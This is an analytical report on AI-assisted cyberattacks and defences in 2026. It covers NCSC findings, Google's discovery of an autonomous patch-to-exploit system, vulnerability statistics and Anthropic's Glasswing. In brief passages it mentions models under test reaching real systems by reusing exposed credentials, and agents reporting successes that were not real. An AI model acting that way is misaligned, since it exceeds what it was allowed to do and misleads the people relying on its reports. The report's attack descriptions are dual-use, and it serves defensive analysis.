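Individual cases cannot show whether such attacks are becoming more frequent, but the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* covers many incidents. The agency said on 24 November that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents in which attackers used agent scaffolds that security testers had built for authorised work.

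*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI agents tried to find and exploit weaknesses in organisations' internet-facing services one after another. Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attackers a foothold in a network, which a person or an agent could then use. Some of these intrusions may have needed an experienced attacker to complete them.

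None of the weaknesses was new, and the NCSC added that the agents' tools gave them no capability beyond what a typical attacker would already have had. It also wrote that the scaffolds contributed to "an uplift in capability". The two statements are compatible because the first is about the security programs an agent runs and the second is about the agent itself. Compared with people working without them, the agents were faster, searched exhaustively, learned from failures immediately, and were cheap to run in large numbers. An attacker could always have looked for a forgotten key on a company's website, but few would have checked every page of every company's site. The NCSC warned that agents could find weaknesses in minutes that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

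Learning from failures may be the most important of these advantages, since by Lohn's calculation an attacker who learns may need only about 13 failures to get through ten weak defences. The NCSC found the agents' activity noisy and easy to detect, which helps defenders notice those failures. If defenders had a one in five chance of spotting each failure, an attacker who failed 13 times would go unnoticed only about 5 per cent of the time. But detection helps only if somebody responds before the agent succeeds, and the NCSC warned that future scaffolds might be designed for stealth.

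The agency attributed the low cost of these attacks to widely available scaffolds, used with either cheap, capable open models or commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. A reseller can make it hard for a commercial model's developer to know who is using it. One scaffold attracted most of the attention. Martin notes that it was reportedly behind a compromise of the European Commission in October, and that the FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. When attackers of very different skill use the same software, investigators can learn less about who they are from the traces it leaves.

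The NCSC concluded that ordinary good security could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. This agrees with Amazon's account of the attacker who gave up on well-maintained targets. The attackers the NCSC described did not need to do anything as difficult as solving AISI's Zero Energy range, which the strongest models did despite many standard defences. Ordinary security may therefore not be enough against those models.

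Neither Martin nor Faisal says how large the rise was. The timing is at least consistent with other reporting. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, published on 22 September, Martin wrote that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months without a comparable rise in attacks. Agents had also been finding familiar weaknesses without criminals involved. In the summer of 2026, models that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were testing reached real systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

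### Exploits written from published fixes

Google's reports contain more evidence of exploit writing, and their findings escalated during 2026. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers in late 2025 becoming more productive at studying targets, deceiving people and developing malware. In May, the group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI, and thought it might have prevented the exploit's use. In September, according to CyberInsider, the group described a criminal who had used several agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in less than six hours.

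The September edition also said that Google had not yet seen attackers deploy a fully autonomous system against real targets. Two months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers had done so. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) explains that the system compared the code of popular web applications before and after each announced fix, worked out what flaw the fix had removed, wrote an exploit and ran it automatically. Google found the system on a server the attacker had left exposed. The attacker had connected it to several models, some commercial and some running on the attacker's own machines.

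Google says that the system automated the "discovery" of vulnerabilities, meaning that it worked out flaws the software's developers had already found and fixed. The system still wrote new exploit code for each flaw. This is a sensible way to use a model, because a published fix gives much the same head start as the descriptions that helped Fang and colleagues' GPT-4 agent. Google thinks attackers may find this more efficient than searching for zero-days, since there is only a limited amount of code to examine.

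It is much less certain how well the system worked. According to Matthews, Google did not disclose how many organisations it had successfully attacked. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, writes that Google's analysts "believe" the attack was the first that AI ran from beginning to end. The analysts had direct evidence of the software, its settings and data stolen from victims, which suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. They inferred from comments in the code that the attackers spoke Russian, but did not name a group or a government.

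Some or all of the stolen data could have come from more ordinary break-ins, because the same server held scripts for guessing passwords and for keeping control of hacked websites. A system can also run without a human and still fail most of the time. The case is good evidence that an attacker had built and used an automatic exploit writer, but weaker evidence that the tool had compromised many victims.

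Other incidents suggest that people can now write exploits for newly published flaws very quickly. In late August, attackers exploited two zero-days in printer-management software. Riley reports that researchers then used language models to write working exploits within a day of the flaws' disclosure. Four days after disclosure, attackers in another campaign began using exploits for the same flaws, which they are believed to have built with AI, and hit hundreds of organisations. In one of these, the intruder gained control of the whole network within minutes. Riley does not report that AI had any part in the original zero-day attacks.

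AI has also produced many exploits that do not work. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. This is only a nuisance for an attacker who can test each one automatically, but a novice who picks one at random may get nowhere, and defenders have to work out which of the hundreds deserve attention.

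More established attackers seem to use agents for parts of an intrusion. Google saw one actor use a publicly available scaffold during an intrusion in the American aerospace sector, and another use a customised version of a different public scaffold to scan organisations across Asia. Google said these scaffolds automated separate steps of live intrusions. A group linked to China was building its own automated system, probably for espionage.

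Google's findings and the NCSC's conflict less than their headlines suggest. Both describe attacks on known weaknesses. John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said, much as the NCSC did, that most attackers were not using groundbreaking methods but were going after unfixed problems with greater speed and scale. If the two disagree, it is about capability. An attacker who once had to wait for somebody else to publish an exploit can now have one written within days or less, which is new for many criminals, though an expert could already do it. The NCSC was describing the incidents it usually hears about, while the exploit-writing system Google described was the most advanced system it had found.

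### Which attacks go unseen

Nobody has a random sample of attacks that used AI. The public cases are those that somebody noticed, recognised as involving AI and decided to publish, and each of these steps biases the sample.

AI developers see only their own users. The hacker who breached 100 companies used models from two developers, and the exploit writer that Google found was connected to several models, including some that no outside company could monitor. A developer might see one harmless-looking piece of such an operation without knowing its purpose. The 832 banned accounts that Anthropic reviewed belonged to people it had caught, so they are a poor guide to attackers who are more careful or use open models. If a developer gets better at banning people, some will move elsewhere, and misuse may appear to fall when it has only become less visible.

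Investigators catch noisy attacks more often than quiet ones. Suppose attackers used AI in 100 intrusions, 80 noisy and 20 quiet, and investigators detected half of the noisy ones but only one in twenty of the quiet ones. They would find 40 noisy attacks and one quiet one, and might conclude that almost all AI attacks were noisy. Investigators may also overstate how much attackers rely on known weaknesses, because defenders know what an attempt on an old flaw looks like but may miss a zero-day entirely.

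Careless attackers are also overrepresented in the public record. Amazon and Google learned so much because attackers had left their files on servers that outsiders could read. Someone skilled enough to write exploits for hardened software is probably less likely to make that mistake. The public record may therefore describe attackers of low or moderate skill fairly well but contain very little about the best.

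Proving that an attacker used AI is difficult even when investigators have found the intrusion, because an exploit does the same thing whether a person or a model wrote it. Investigators look for clues such as odd comments in the code or the signature of a well-known scaffold, but attackers can remove comments, and a person can run code that somebody else generated with AI. These problems lead investigators to undercount attacks that used AI. They can also overcount them if they mistake an ordinary script for an agent because it is fast and persistent.

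Better recognition of AI-assisted attacks could also make a rise in them look larger than it is. If investigators identified one in ten in August and three in ten by November, after learning what the common scaffolds looked like, recorded cases would triple without any increase in attacks. The NCSC's finding probably reflects more than better recognition, since the autumn campaigns were large and cheap to run. But a rise in reported AI attacks doesn't imply an equal rise in attacks overall, because some of these attackers would otherwise have used older methods.

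Victims often have reasons to keep quiet about attacks, while AI developers and security companies have incentives to publish reports of them. AI developers can show that they police their products, and their reports also advertise how capable those products are. Security companies sell protection against the attacks they describe, and Google told Matthews that it was developing AI tools to find and repair flaws first. These incentives don't make the reports false, but they make the undisclosed details more important, such as how many attacks succeeded and how many failed.

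These biases mean that the lack of public cases of AI finding and exploiting zero-days is weak evidence that none have happened. Such cases may also be lacking because attackers mostly had no unsafeguarded access to the models that have done this in laboratory tests, and because known weaknesses still gave them plenty of victims. If that is the main reason, more cases should appear as open models catch up and owners fix the easy problems.

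A company that responds to break-ins could learn more by checking a random sample of all its cases for signs that the attacker used AI. Repeating this every few months with the same criteria would give a better idea of the trend than a collection of striking incidents. The samples would still miss break-ins that no victim had noticed.

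## Vulnerability counts, exploitation counts and defenders' use of AI

Counts of recorded flaws and of flaws used in attacks are a useful check on case reports, which cannot show how common AI-assisted attacks have become. In 2026, the number of recorded flaws roughly doubled, while the number attackers were known to use rose by 10 to 67 per cent, depending on the source and the period. AI has clearly helped people find more flaws. Its effect on attacks is much harder to see in these figures, and there is little evidence yet that AI has reduced break-ins.

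The statistics are also better evidence about exploit writing than about automating operations, because they count flaws rather than victims. Using agents to try one old flaw on ten thousand networks adds at most one to the total, and guessing weak passwords adds nothing. Automated attacks could therefore increase greatly without changing these counts.

### A doubling in recorded flaws

Most publicly reported flaws get a number in an international list called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). *Patch, Track, Repeat*, a newsletter from Cisco's security research group Talos, counted 48,196 new entries in 2025. VulnCheck, a company that tracks flaws and their use in attacks, reported in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that the 2026 total had reached 93,450 by early November. It put the total above 100,000 by the middle of the month,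 which exceeded the 96,000 that experts had projected for the whole year as recently as September, as Greig (2026) reported in *Google*.

Microsoft's count of security advisories rose even faster. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that the company averaged about 100 a month before June, then issued 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Attackers had already exploited three of September's flaws and one of October's when Microsoft published them.

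Part of the overall rise has nothing to do with AI. According to Zero Day Clock, a public site that tracks flaws and exploitation, more organisations are now allowed to issue CVE numbers, so they file more records. But that can't explain a fourteenfold increase at one company, and it doesn't easily explain the sudden rise in serious flaws. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) found that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The timing suggests that AI was the main cause.

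Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. That seems likely for any one model, but a better model may find flaws that an earlier one missed.

### How many flaws attackers use

Attackers are often said to exploit about 1.4 per cent of flaws. If that percentage stayed the same while the total number of flaws rose from 48,196 to 100,000, the number exploited would rise from about 675 to 1,400. A constant percentage would therefore still leave defenders with about twice as many dangerous flaws to deal with.

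The actual counts have risen less than that. The 1.4 per cent comes from *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a VulnCheck report on the first half of the year. It is the number of flaws added to VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws, divided by the number of new CVEs. Many of the additions are older flaws, so the figure is not the share of new flaws that attackers exploited. It has been falling since a peak of 2.7 per cent in late 2023. VulnCheck added 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, 10 per cent more than in the previous six months, while new CVEs rose by 45 per cent.

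The ratio has probably fallen further since June. Zero Day Clock combines several lists of exploited flaws, including VulnCheck's, and counted 674 additions in the first eight months of 2026. To reach 1,400 by mid-November, the count would have had to rise more in eleven weeks than it did in those eight months.

Other counts rose faster than VulnCheck's. Hinton reports that additions to the US government's list of known exploited flaws rose by 37 per cent in a year, while CVEs rose by 105 per cent. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. The monthly averages below compare Google's figures, as reported in Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), with VulnCheck's.

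| Flaws used in attacks, per month | Earlier period | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, all | 75 (second half of 2025) | 83 (January to June) | +10% |
| VulnCheck, used by the day of publication | 21 (2025) | 19 (January to June) | −9% |
| Google, all | 10.6 (2025) | 17.6 (January to August) | +67% |
| Google, zero-days | 8 (2025) | 11 (January to August) | +38% |
| Google, rated high-risk | 2.3 (2025) | 9.4 (January to August) | 4 times |

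Google attributes most of the growth to known flaws, and suggests that attackers may be using AI to work out exploits from published fixes. By the averages in the table, zero-days account for about three of the seven extra flaws a month, so Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, understates the rise in zero-days by calling it marginal. Eleven zero-days a month would come to about 130 a year, compared with the 90 that Google Threat Intelligence Group counted in 2025, 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023.

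VulnCheck's nearest equivalent to Google's count fell slightly. It counts flaws that attackers used on or before the day the CVE appeared, which can include flaws that already had a fix. Its 2026 figures also stop in June, two months before Google's. Because the two counts moved in opposite directions, the evidence that attackers are using more zero-days is suggestive at best.

The number of known flaws has so far grown much faster than the number of exploited ones, as we would expect from Saxe's argument. But the number of exploited flaws is still rising, and the fourfold increase in Google's high-risk category is hard to reconcile with the idea that extra exploits make little difference. Some of that increase could be due to the rise in disclosures of high-risk flaws, from 131 in January to 350 in August.

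It is also early to judge from exploitation counts, because attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication. VulnCheck (2026) found that fewer than half of the 884 flaws it added to its list of exploited flaws in 2025 had CVE numbers from that year, so some flaws disclosed in the summer of 2026 may not appear on such lists until 2027. VulnCheck's half-year figures also predate the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC saw from September.

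### How reporting effort shapes the counts

VulnCheck listed 495 exploited flaws in six months and Google 141 in eight, so they are counting different things. The US government's list is also narrower than VulnCheck's. In the first half of 2026, attackers used 61 of VulnCheck's newly listed flaws against the company's decoy computers, but only 12 of those 61 were on the government's list.

Exploitation counts depend heavily on who is looking, as a case from November shows. VulnCheck issued CVE numbers for a large batch of flaws in OpenEMR, free software for keeping medical records, and then set up decoys in seven countries (Baines, 2026, *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*). The first attacks arrived the next day, and over 23 days the company recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws. All eight went onto VulnCheck's list and none onto the government's. The attacks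 were real, but they came from only 12 internet addresses and might never have been counted without the decoys.

Similar effects can distort long-term trends. A third of the flaws Garrity counted were in content management systems, which people use to run websites, and many of those flaws were in WordPress add-ons. The number of exploited flaws began rising steeply in 2024, around the time a few companies started issuing far more CVE numbers for those add-ons.

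Flaws found by AI are probably undercounted because CVE records have no standard label for them. Markovic adds that cloud companies often fix such flaws on their own servers without requesting a CVE number.

Counts of published exploits are an even worse measure of how AI has changed exploit writing. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August, which puts 2026 on course for about 40 per cent more than 2025. AI is driving much of the increase, but a lot of what it produces is fake. The most common reason for rejecting a GitHub posting was that it contained no exploit code.

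### Time from disclosure to exploitation

According to Garrity, the median time from a flaw's publication to evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. A figure from Rapid7, another security company, sounds far more alarming, with 71% of vulnerability exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 starting within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

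The two figures must describe different sets of flaws, because if 71 per cent of exploitation started within a week, the median would be less than a week. VulnCheck includes old flaws that attackers have only now begun to use, so one flaw from 2019 can add a delay of several years to its data. Figures for new flaws are more useful for deciding how quickly to install a new fix.

VulnCheck's median could have fallen because attackers got faster or because investigators added fewer old flaws. The number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication is a better test of attackers' speed. It was about 200 for the first half of 2026, in line with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024, even though attackers had far more new flaws to choose from.

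Speed still matters a great deal for the flaws attackers do choose. Google described a serious flaw that a third party's AI research agent had found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was using it within four days of publication, and five more within seven. The defender's discovery left owners who did not install the fix within days exposed to attackers who might otherwise never have known about the flaw.

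Many owners take much longer than that. *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated* (Sultan, 2026) reports that Verizon also found that fixing flaws was taking longer. These flaws were already on the government's list, so owners had good reason to prioritize them.

### Whether flaws found by AI are more dangerous

Half of the flaws that Google identified as probably found by AI would let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26 per cent of other flaws. Of these flaws, 39 per cent were low-risk, compared with 69 per cent of the others. Google thinks the differences are largely because researchers tend to point their agents at important infrastructure and security boundaries.

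VulnCheck found no sign that attackers prefer vulnerabilities discovered with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities attributed to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3 per cent, which Garrity compares with the overall rate of 1.4 per cent. In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, Poireault (2026) reports a VulnCheck researcher's conclusion that AI was so far helping vulnerability research more than exploitation.

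But the comparison is flawed because old flaws inflate the numerator of the 1.4 per cent, whereas the 1.3 per cent is a true share of a fixed group of flaws. A fairer baseline would be the share of all recent flaws that attackers have used. VulnCheck's figures imply about 35,000 new CVEs in the first half of 2026, of which attackers used about 200, or 0.6 per cent, within a month. On that basis, AI-found flaws might be about twice as likely to be exploited, but some of them have been public for longer than a month, and 14 cases are too few to support a firm conclusion.

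### Project Glasswing and the gap between finding and fixing

The best-documented defensive use of AI is Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Since April 2026, Anthropic has given selected companies and open-source developers access to Mythos models to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source software for flaws and reports them to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. Google has an agent, Big Sleep, that also finds software flaws.

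On 2 November, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 37,966 vulnerability candidates generated by a model, of which outside reviewers had checked only 6,376 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid*, 2026). A separate public ledger contained 7,349 entries. Poireault (2026) gives VulnCheck's breakdown in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

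| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

VulnCheck concluded that Glasswing was overwhelming maintainers with unimpressive findings. It stressed that only a tiny fraction of the 37,966 candidates had been fixed, but it makes little sense to blame maintainers or Anthropic for not fixing candidates that nobody has checked. Of the flaws Anthropic had reported, 4.3 per cent were marked fixed.

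That is still very low, and recent reports explain only part of it. On 8 September, the ledger had about 2,290 entries that were not fixed, withdrawn or duplicates. Over the next eight weeks, it recorded only 15 more fixes. Maintainers may have been fixing very little, but the ledger was also missing at least some fixes. VulnCheck had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger, and notes that Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that by the end of November Anthropic counted 629 confirmed fixes among 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, or 12 per cent.

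Anthropic had not responded to Poireault's request for comment by publication. A month earlier, it had conceded part of the problem in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), which describes human validation of findings as the bottleneck. The new service lets maintainers request a scan and assess the results themselves. Anthropic also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything at once. Maintainers receive findings sooner this way, but they have to check them instead of Anthropic's staff.

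KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's dashboard and agreed with only part of the criticism. It argues that outsiders can measure only the open-source work. When a partner such as Microsoft or Cisco uses the model to find and fix flaws in its own products, the ledger doesn't show it. The Glasswing project's total effect could therefore be much larger than 629 fixes, but nobody outside the companies can check.

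VulnCheck also doubted Anthropic's claim that 94.2 per cent of reviewed findings were genuine, given the many duplicates and withdrawals. Duplicates are a poor reason for doubt, because a flaw that someone else has already reported is still genuine. A better reason is that, between late August and early November, the dashboard's count of reviewed findings rose by 1,368 while its count of findings confirmed as valid rose by 1,433. Anthropic must therefore have revised some earlier verdicts or changed what it counted.

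Results for unreviewed findings can be much worse. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34, the project rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and left nine undecided. Curl is only one project, and other maintainers might define a vulnerability more loosely, but each false report takes time a maintainer could have spent on a real flaw. Findings elsewhere have been more useful. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) describes a search of 25 projects that uncovered protections that had silently stopped working and led to fixes in OpenSSH, a program administrators use to log in to computers remotely.

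Flaws get fixed faster when the organisation that finds them also controls the software. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October. Although an "issue" in a company's own network may be much easier to fix than a flaw in a program used by millions of people, the contrast with open-source projects is striking. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic reorganised access to its models into three tiers in October, and that experts still saw fixing as the bottleneck.

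The backlog matters more if other people can find the same flaws. Researchers traditionally give a software maker about 90 days to release a fix before they publish a flaw. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in 2027. According to *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026), the deadlines are shorter because AI makes it more likely that someone else will rediscover a flaw. More than a fifth of the ledger's entries were duplicates, which supports this, although some could be repeats of Anthropic's own findings. If maintainers can't keep up, more flaws will become public before a fix is available.

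### Authorised testing and incident response

Defenders can also use agents to look for weaknesses in how their own networks are set up. The British government tried this in Project DROMOS, which Martin reports was planned as a four-week pilot. The government extended it to live systems, where it found hundreds of potential security issues, some critical. Britain has since set aside £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the wider economy, and £60 million for the first phase of a national network of defensive agents. As with Glasswing, finding potential issues is only the first step, and the government did not say how many it had fixed.

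After a break-in, responders have to work out what the intruder did, remove every way back in, and fix the weakness that let the intruder in. *SecRespond*, a benchmark by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), tests how well models can help. The researchers attacked ten cloud computers running a range of operating systems, using scenarios chosen to resemble 372 real incidents. They gave agents a frozen copy of each computer's disk, along with the alerts and scan results from its security software. The agents had to report what had happened and write a plan to repair the damage. Security experts divided each case into checkpoints, for a total of 280, and three language models graded the answers.

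Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the 23 models, averaging 72.4 per cent across detection and planning. No model found every problem and planned every repair on any of the ten computers. Every model was better at detecting problems than at planning repairs, and for GPT-5.5 the gap was 34.7 points. Agents usually dealt with whatever had triggered an alert, but were worse at searching the disk for intrusions that had not triggered one. They also tended to suggest the obvious first repair and leave out the rest.

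Partial credit can make these results look better than they would be in practice. Models scored an average of 58.8 per cent for detecting the mechanisms intruders leave behind to keep access. If a model had that chance of finding each mechanism and an intruder had left three, it would find all three only about 20 per cent of the time, and missing one could let the intruder return. A human responder working with the model might catch what it missed, but Wang and colleagues did not test that. The agents also worked on a copy of the disk and did not carry out their plans, so the benchmark cannot show whether the repairs would have worked or how quickly a model could have contained a live attack. More recent models would probably score higher.

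### From a found flaw to a prevented break-in

Finding a flaw, writing an exploit for it, installing a fix and preventing a break-in are separate tasks, and AI has affected them to very different degrees.

AI has demonstrably changed how flaws are found. The evidence includes the surge at Microsoft, more than a thousand fixes to the Linux kernel in one month, and thousands of confirmed findings from Glasswing. Anthropic says scores on CyberGym, a crash-reproduction benchmark, rose from under 20 per cent at the start of 2025 to over 85 per cent in 2026.

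AI has also transformed exploit writing in laboratory tests, but its effect on real attacks is less certain. Google's figures are consistent with attackers using AI to exploit more known flaws, but also with better detection or with attackers having a larger number of serious flaws to choose from.

There is much less evidence that AI has sped up the repair of vulnerable computers. AI may well be helping Microsoft write fixes, because the company could not have released so many if writing them had remained as slow as finding flaws used to be. But the published totals don't show who or what wrote each fix. Organizations also have to test each fix and install it on every affected machine, sometimes without interrupting a hospital or factory. Verizon's figures suggest that this work was getting slower in 2026.

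A fix can even make things worse for people who don't install it. Suppose that, if defenders never find a certain flaw, attackers have a chance p of finding and exploiting it themselves. If defenders publish a fix, attackers have a chance q of working out an exploit from it, but can then use it only against the share u of machines that still lack the fix. If the harm per machine is the same in both cases, publishing reduces the expected harm only when

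p > q × u.

If q is 10 per cent and half of the machines are unfixed, publishing helps if attackers had more than a 5 per cent chance of finding the flaw on their own. Better models raise both p and q, so their net effect on the comparison is unclear. Faster installation lowers u, which always helps.

Preventing break-ins is the hardest of the four to measure, because a break-in that never happened leaves no record. Most fixes prevent no break-ins, since attackers would never have used most of the flaws. If they would have used 1 per cent of 5,000 flaws, fixing all 5,000 removes 50 opportunities, and an attacker who loses one may use another. The closest thing to a documented success came in July 2025, when Google said that its agent Big Sleep had found a flaw in the widely used database software SQLite that only attackers had known about, and that SQLite's developers had fixed it before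 the attackers could use it. The claim that an attack was coming rests on Google's own intelligence.

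## Judgements by governments and AI developers

Governments and AI developers must make decisions before researchers have settled how much AI helps attackers. Their published judgements are expert opinions. During 2026, British officials went from forecasting faster versions of familiar attacks to warning that the best models might break into some companies' networks unaided. The safety policies of OpenAI and several other developers cover AI help with both automating cyber operations and writing exploits.

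### The NCSC's forecasts to 2028

NCSC analysts state their forecasts on a probability scale shared across British intelligence. "Likely" means roughly 55 to 75 per cent, "highly likely" 80 to 90 per cent, and "almost certain" at least 95 per cent. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports the main judgements that the agency published on 3 November:

- It is highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028.
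- It is highly likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028.
- It is almost certain that AI will act as a force multiplier.

The ransomware forecast is a modest claim, because a single attack would make it true. If criminals launch ten ransomware attacks on infrastructure a year, and each has a one in ten chance of using AI-powered malware, the chance of at least one AI-powered attack in two years is 88 per cent (1 − 0.9^20), even though about nine in ten attacks would not use AI. The forecast also does not require that the attack would have failed without AI, so it is weak evidence about uplift.

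The NCSC mostly expects AI to help with cyber operations. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports the agency's view that attackers will likely use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of its annual review, the NCSC describes AI as unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

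The agency's caseload helps explain this emphasis. In the year to 31 August 2026, it received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant. Most successful attacks relied on known flaws, stolen credentials or deception. At large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began with phishing, misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a public-facing application or remote service. But these figures end just before the autumn rise in AI-assisted attacks.

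Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, also warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents within months. Martin reports that, at the time, experts had not seen exploitation of flaws rise along with their discovery. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced the "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. This gives Horne's warning some early support, although the NCSC both made the forecast and judged the outcome.

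### The Five Eyes alert of June 2026

On 22 June, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States) issued a joint warning. They expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence within months rather than years.

The statement gives no probabilities and cites no tests. Most of it is advice to executives, such as to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install fixes faster and rehearse for a breach. The agencies say none of this advice is new. The statement also contains a forecast, which has held up well so far. Less than six months after the statement, models solved a simulated network that had no planted way in.

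CyberScoop reported a more specific prediction, that advanced hacking abilities would become broadly available within the year despite developers' attempts to restrict them. That prediction isn't in the statement itself, but later events supported it. Within months, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 in attacks on networks.

### The response to Zero Energy

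The NCSC responded to AISI's result the same day, 1 December, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British enterprise networks. It was most concerned about organisations that fall short of two official security standards, Cyber Essentials and the Cyber Assessment Framework. It expected such attacks to be detectable, and cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation.

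This judgement is much vaguer than those in the annual review. "Possible – perhaps likely" is not a term on the agency's scale, and "a proportion" could mean one network in a hundred or half of them. The NCSC's advice is more specific. It wants owners to fix internet-facing systems within hours rather than days. It also wants them to plan to replace or remove any old internet-facing system that can't be scanned, fixed or monitored, and to assume until then that someone may already have broken in.

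The agency also thinks any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. That seems right even for well-run organisations, because analysts would usually have assumed that an attacker with no known route would need scarce experts to find one. On Zero Energy, a model found a route at a median cost of $168. Like AISI, the NCSC expects open-weight models to catch up during 2027.

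### What later evidence overtook

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review of general-purpose AI, was much more reserved. It concluded that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people, as quoted by TechInformed. The experts cited agents that ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and could not recover from simple errors. They also wrote that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack.

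The AI Security Institute's results on The Last Ones and Zero Energy show that the conclusion about long sequences no longer holds for undefended networks. The exploit-writing system that Google found and the campaign against 1,200 websites made the statement about real attacks outdated in the autumn.

The report's caution still applies where defenders respond, since neither AISI's tests nor the autumn cases show that agents can reliably complete a long intrusion while a competent security team is trying to remove them. But a reader who relied on the report in December 2026, less than a year after its publication, would seriously underestimate what models could do. Such reviews are useful for weighing a large literature, but in this field their conclusions should be cited with their dates.

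### Whether attackers can use AI more freely

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that AI would help attackers more than defenders for now. As Martin reports it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Attackers' work is largely technical and has a clear sign of success, such as an exploit that works or malware that contacts its controller.
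2. Automated tools do well when they can tell whether they have succeeded.
3. Defensive work often has no such sign.
4. A failed attack may cost the attacker nothing, but a mistaken defensive action can disrupt the live system it was meant to protect.
5. So a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.
6. So defenders cannot automate as freely as attackers can, and AI-enabled attacks will probably grow while automated defence struggles to keep up.

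The claim about clear signs of success is strongest for exploit writing, where it matches Heelan's reason for expecting automation. It is weaker for operations, where agents have reported successes that were not real and a mistake may alert the defenders.

Some defensive work is also easy to check. Developers can test a proposed repair to a program by running the program and trying the attack again. In the final of a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in August 2025, AI systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and repaired 43, TechInformed reports. The flaws were artificial, and nobody had to install the repairs on systems in use, such as a hospital's. Chismon's objection therefore applies more to installing a fix than to writing one.

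Nor does every defensive action need a person's approval. Suppose an alert has probability p of being a real attack, acting on it at once would prevent a loss L, and acting on a false alarm would cause disruption costing D. Acting automatically is worthwhile, compared with doing nothing, when

p × L > (1 − p) × D.

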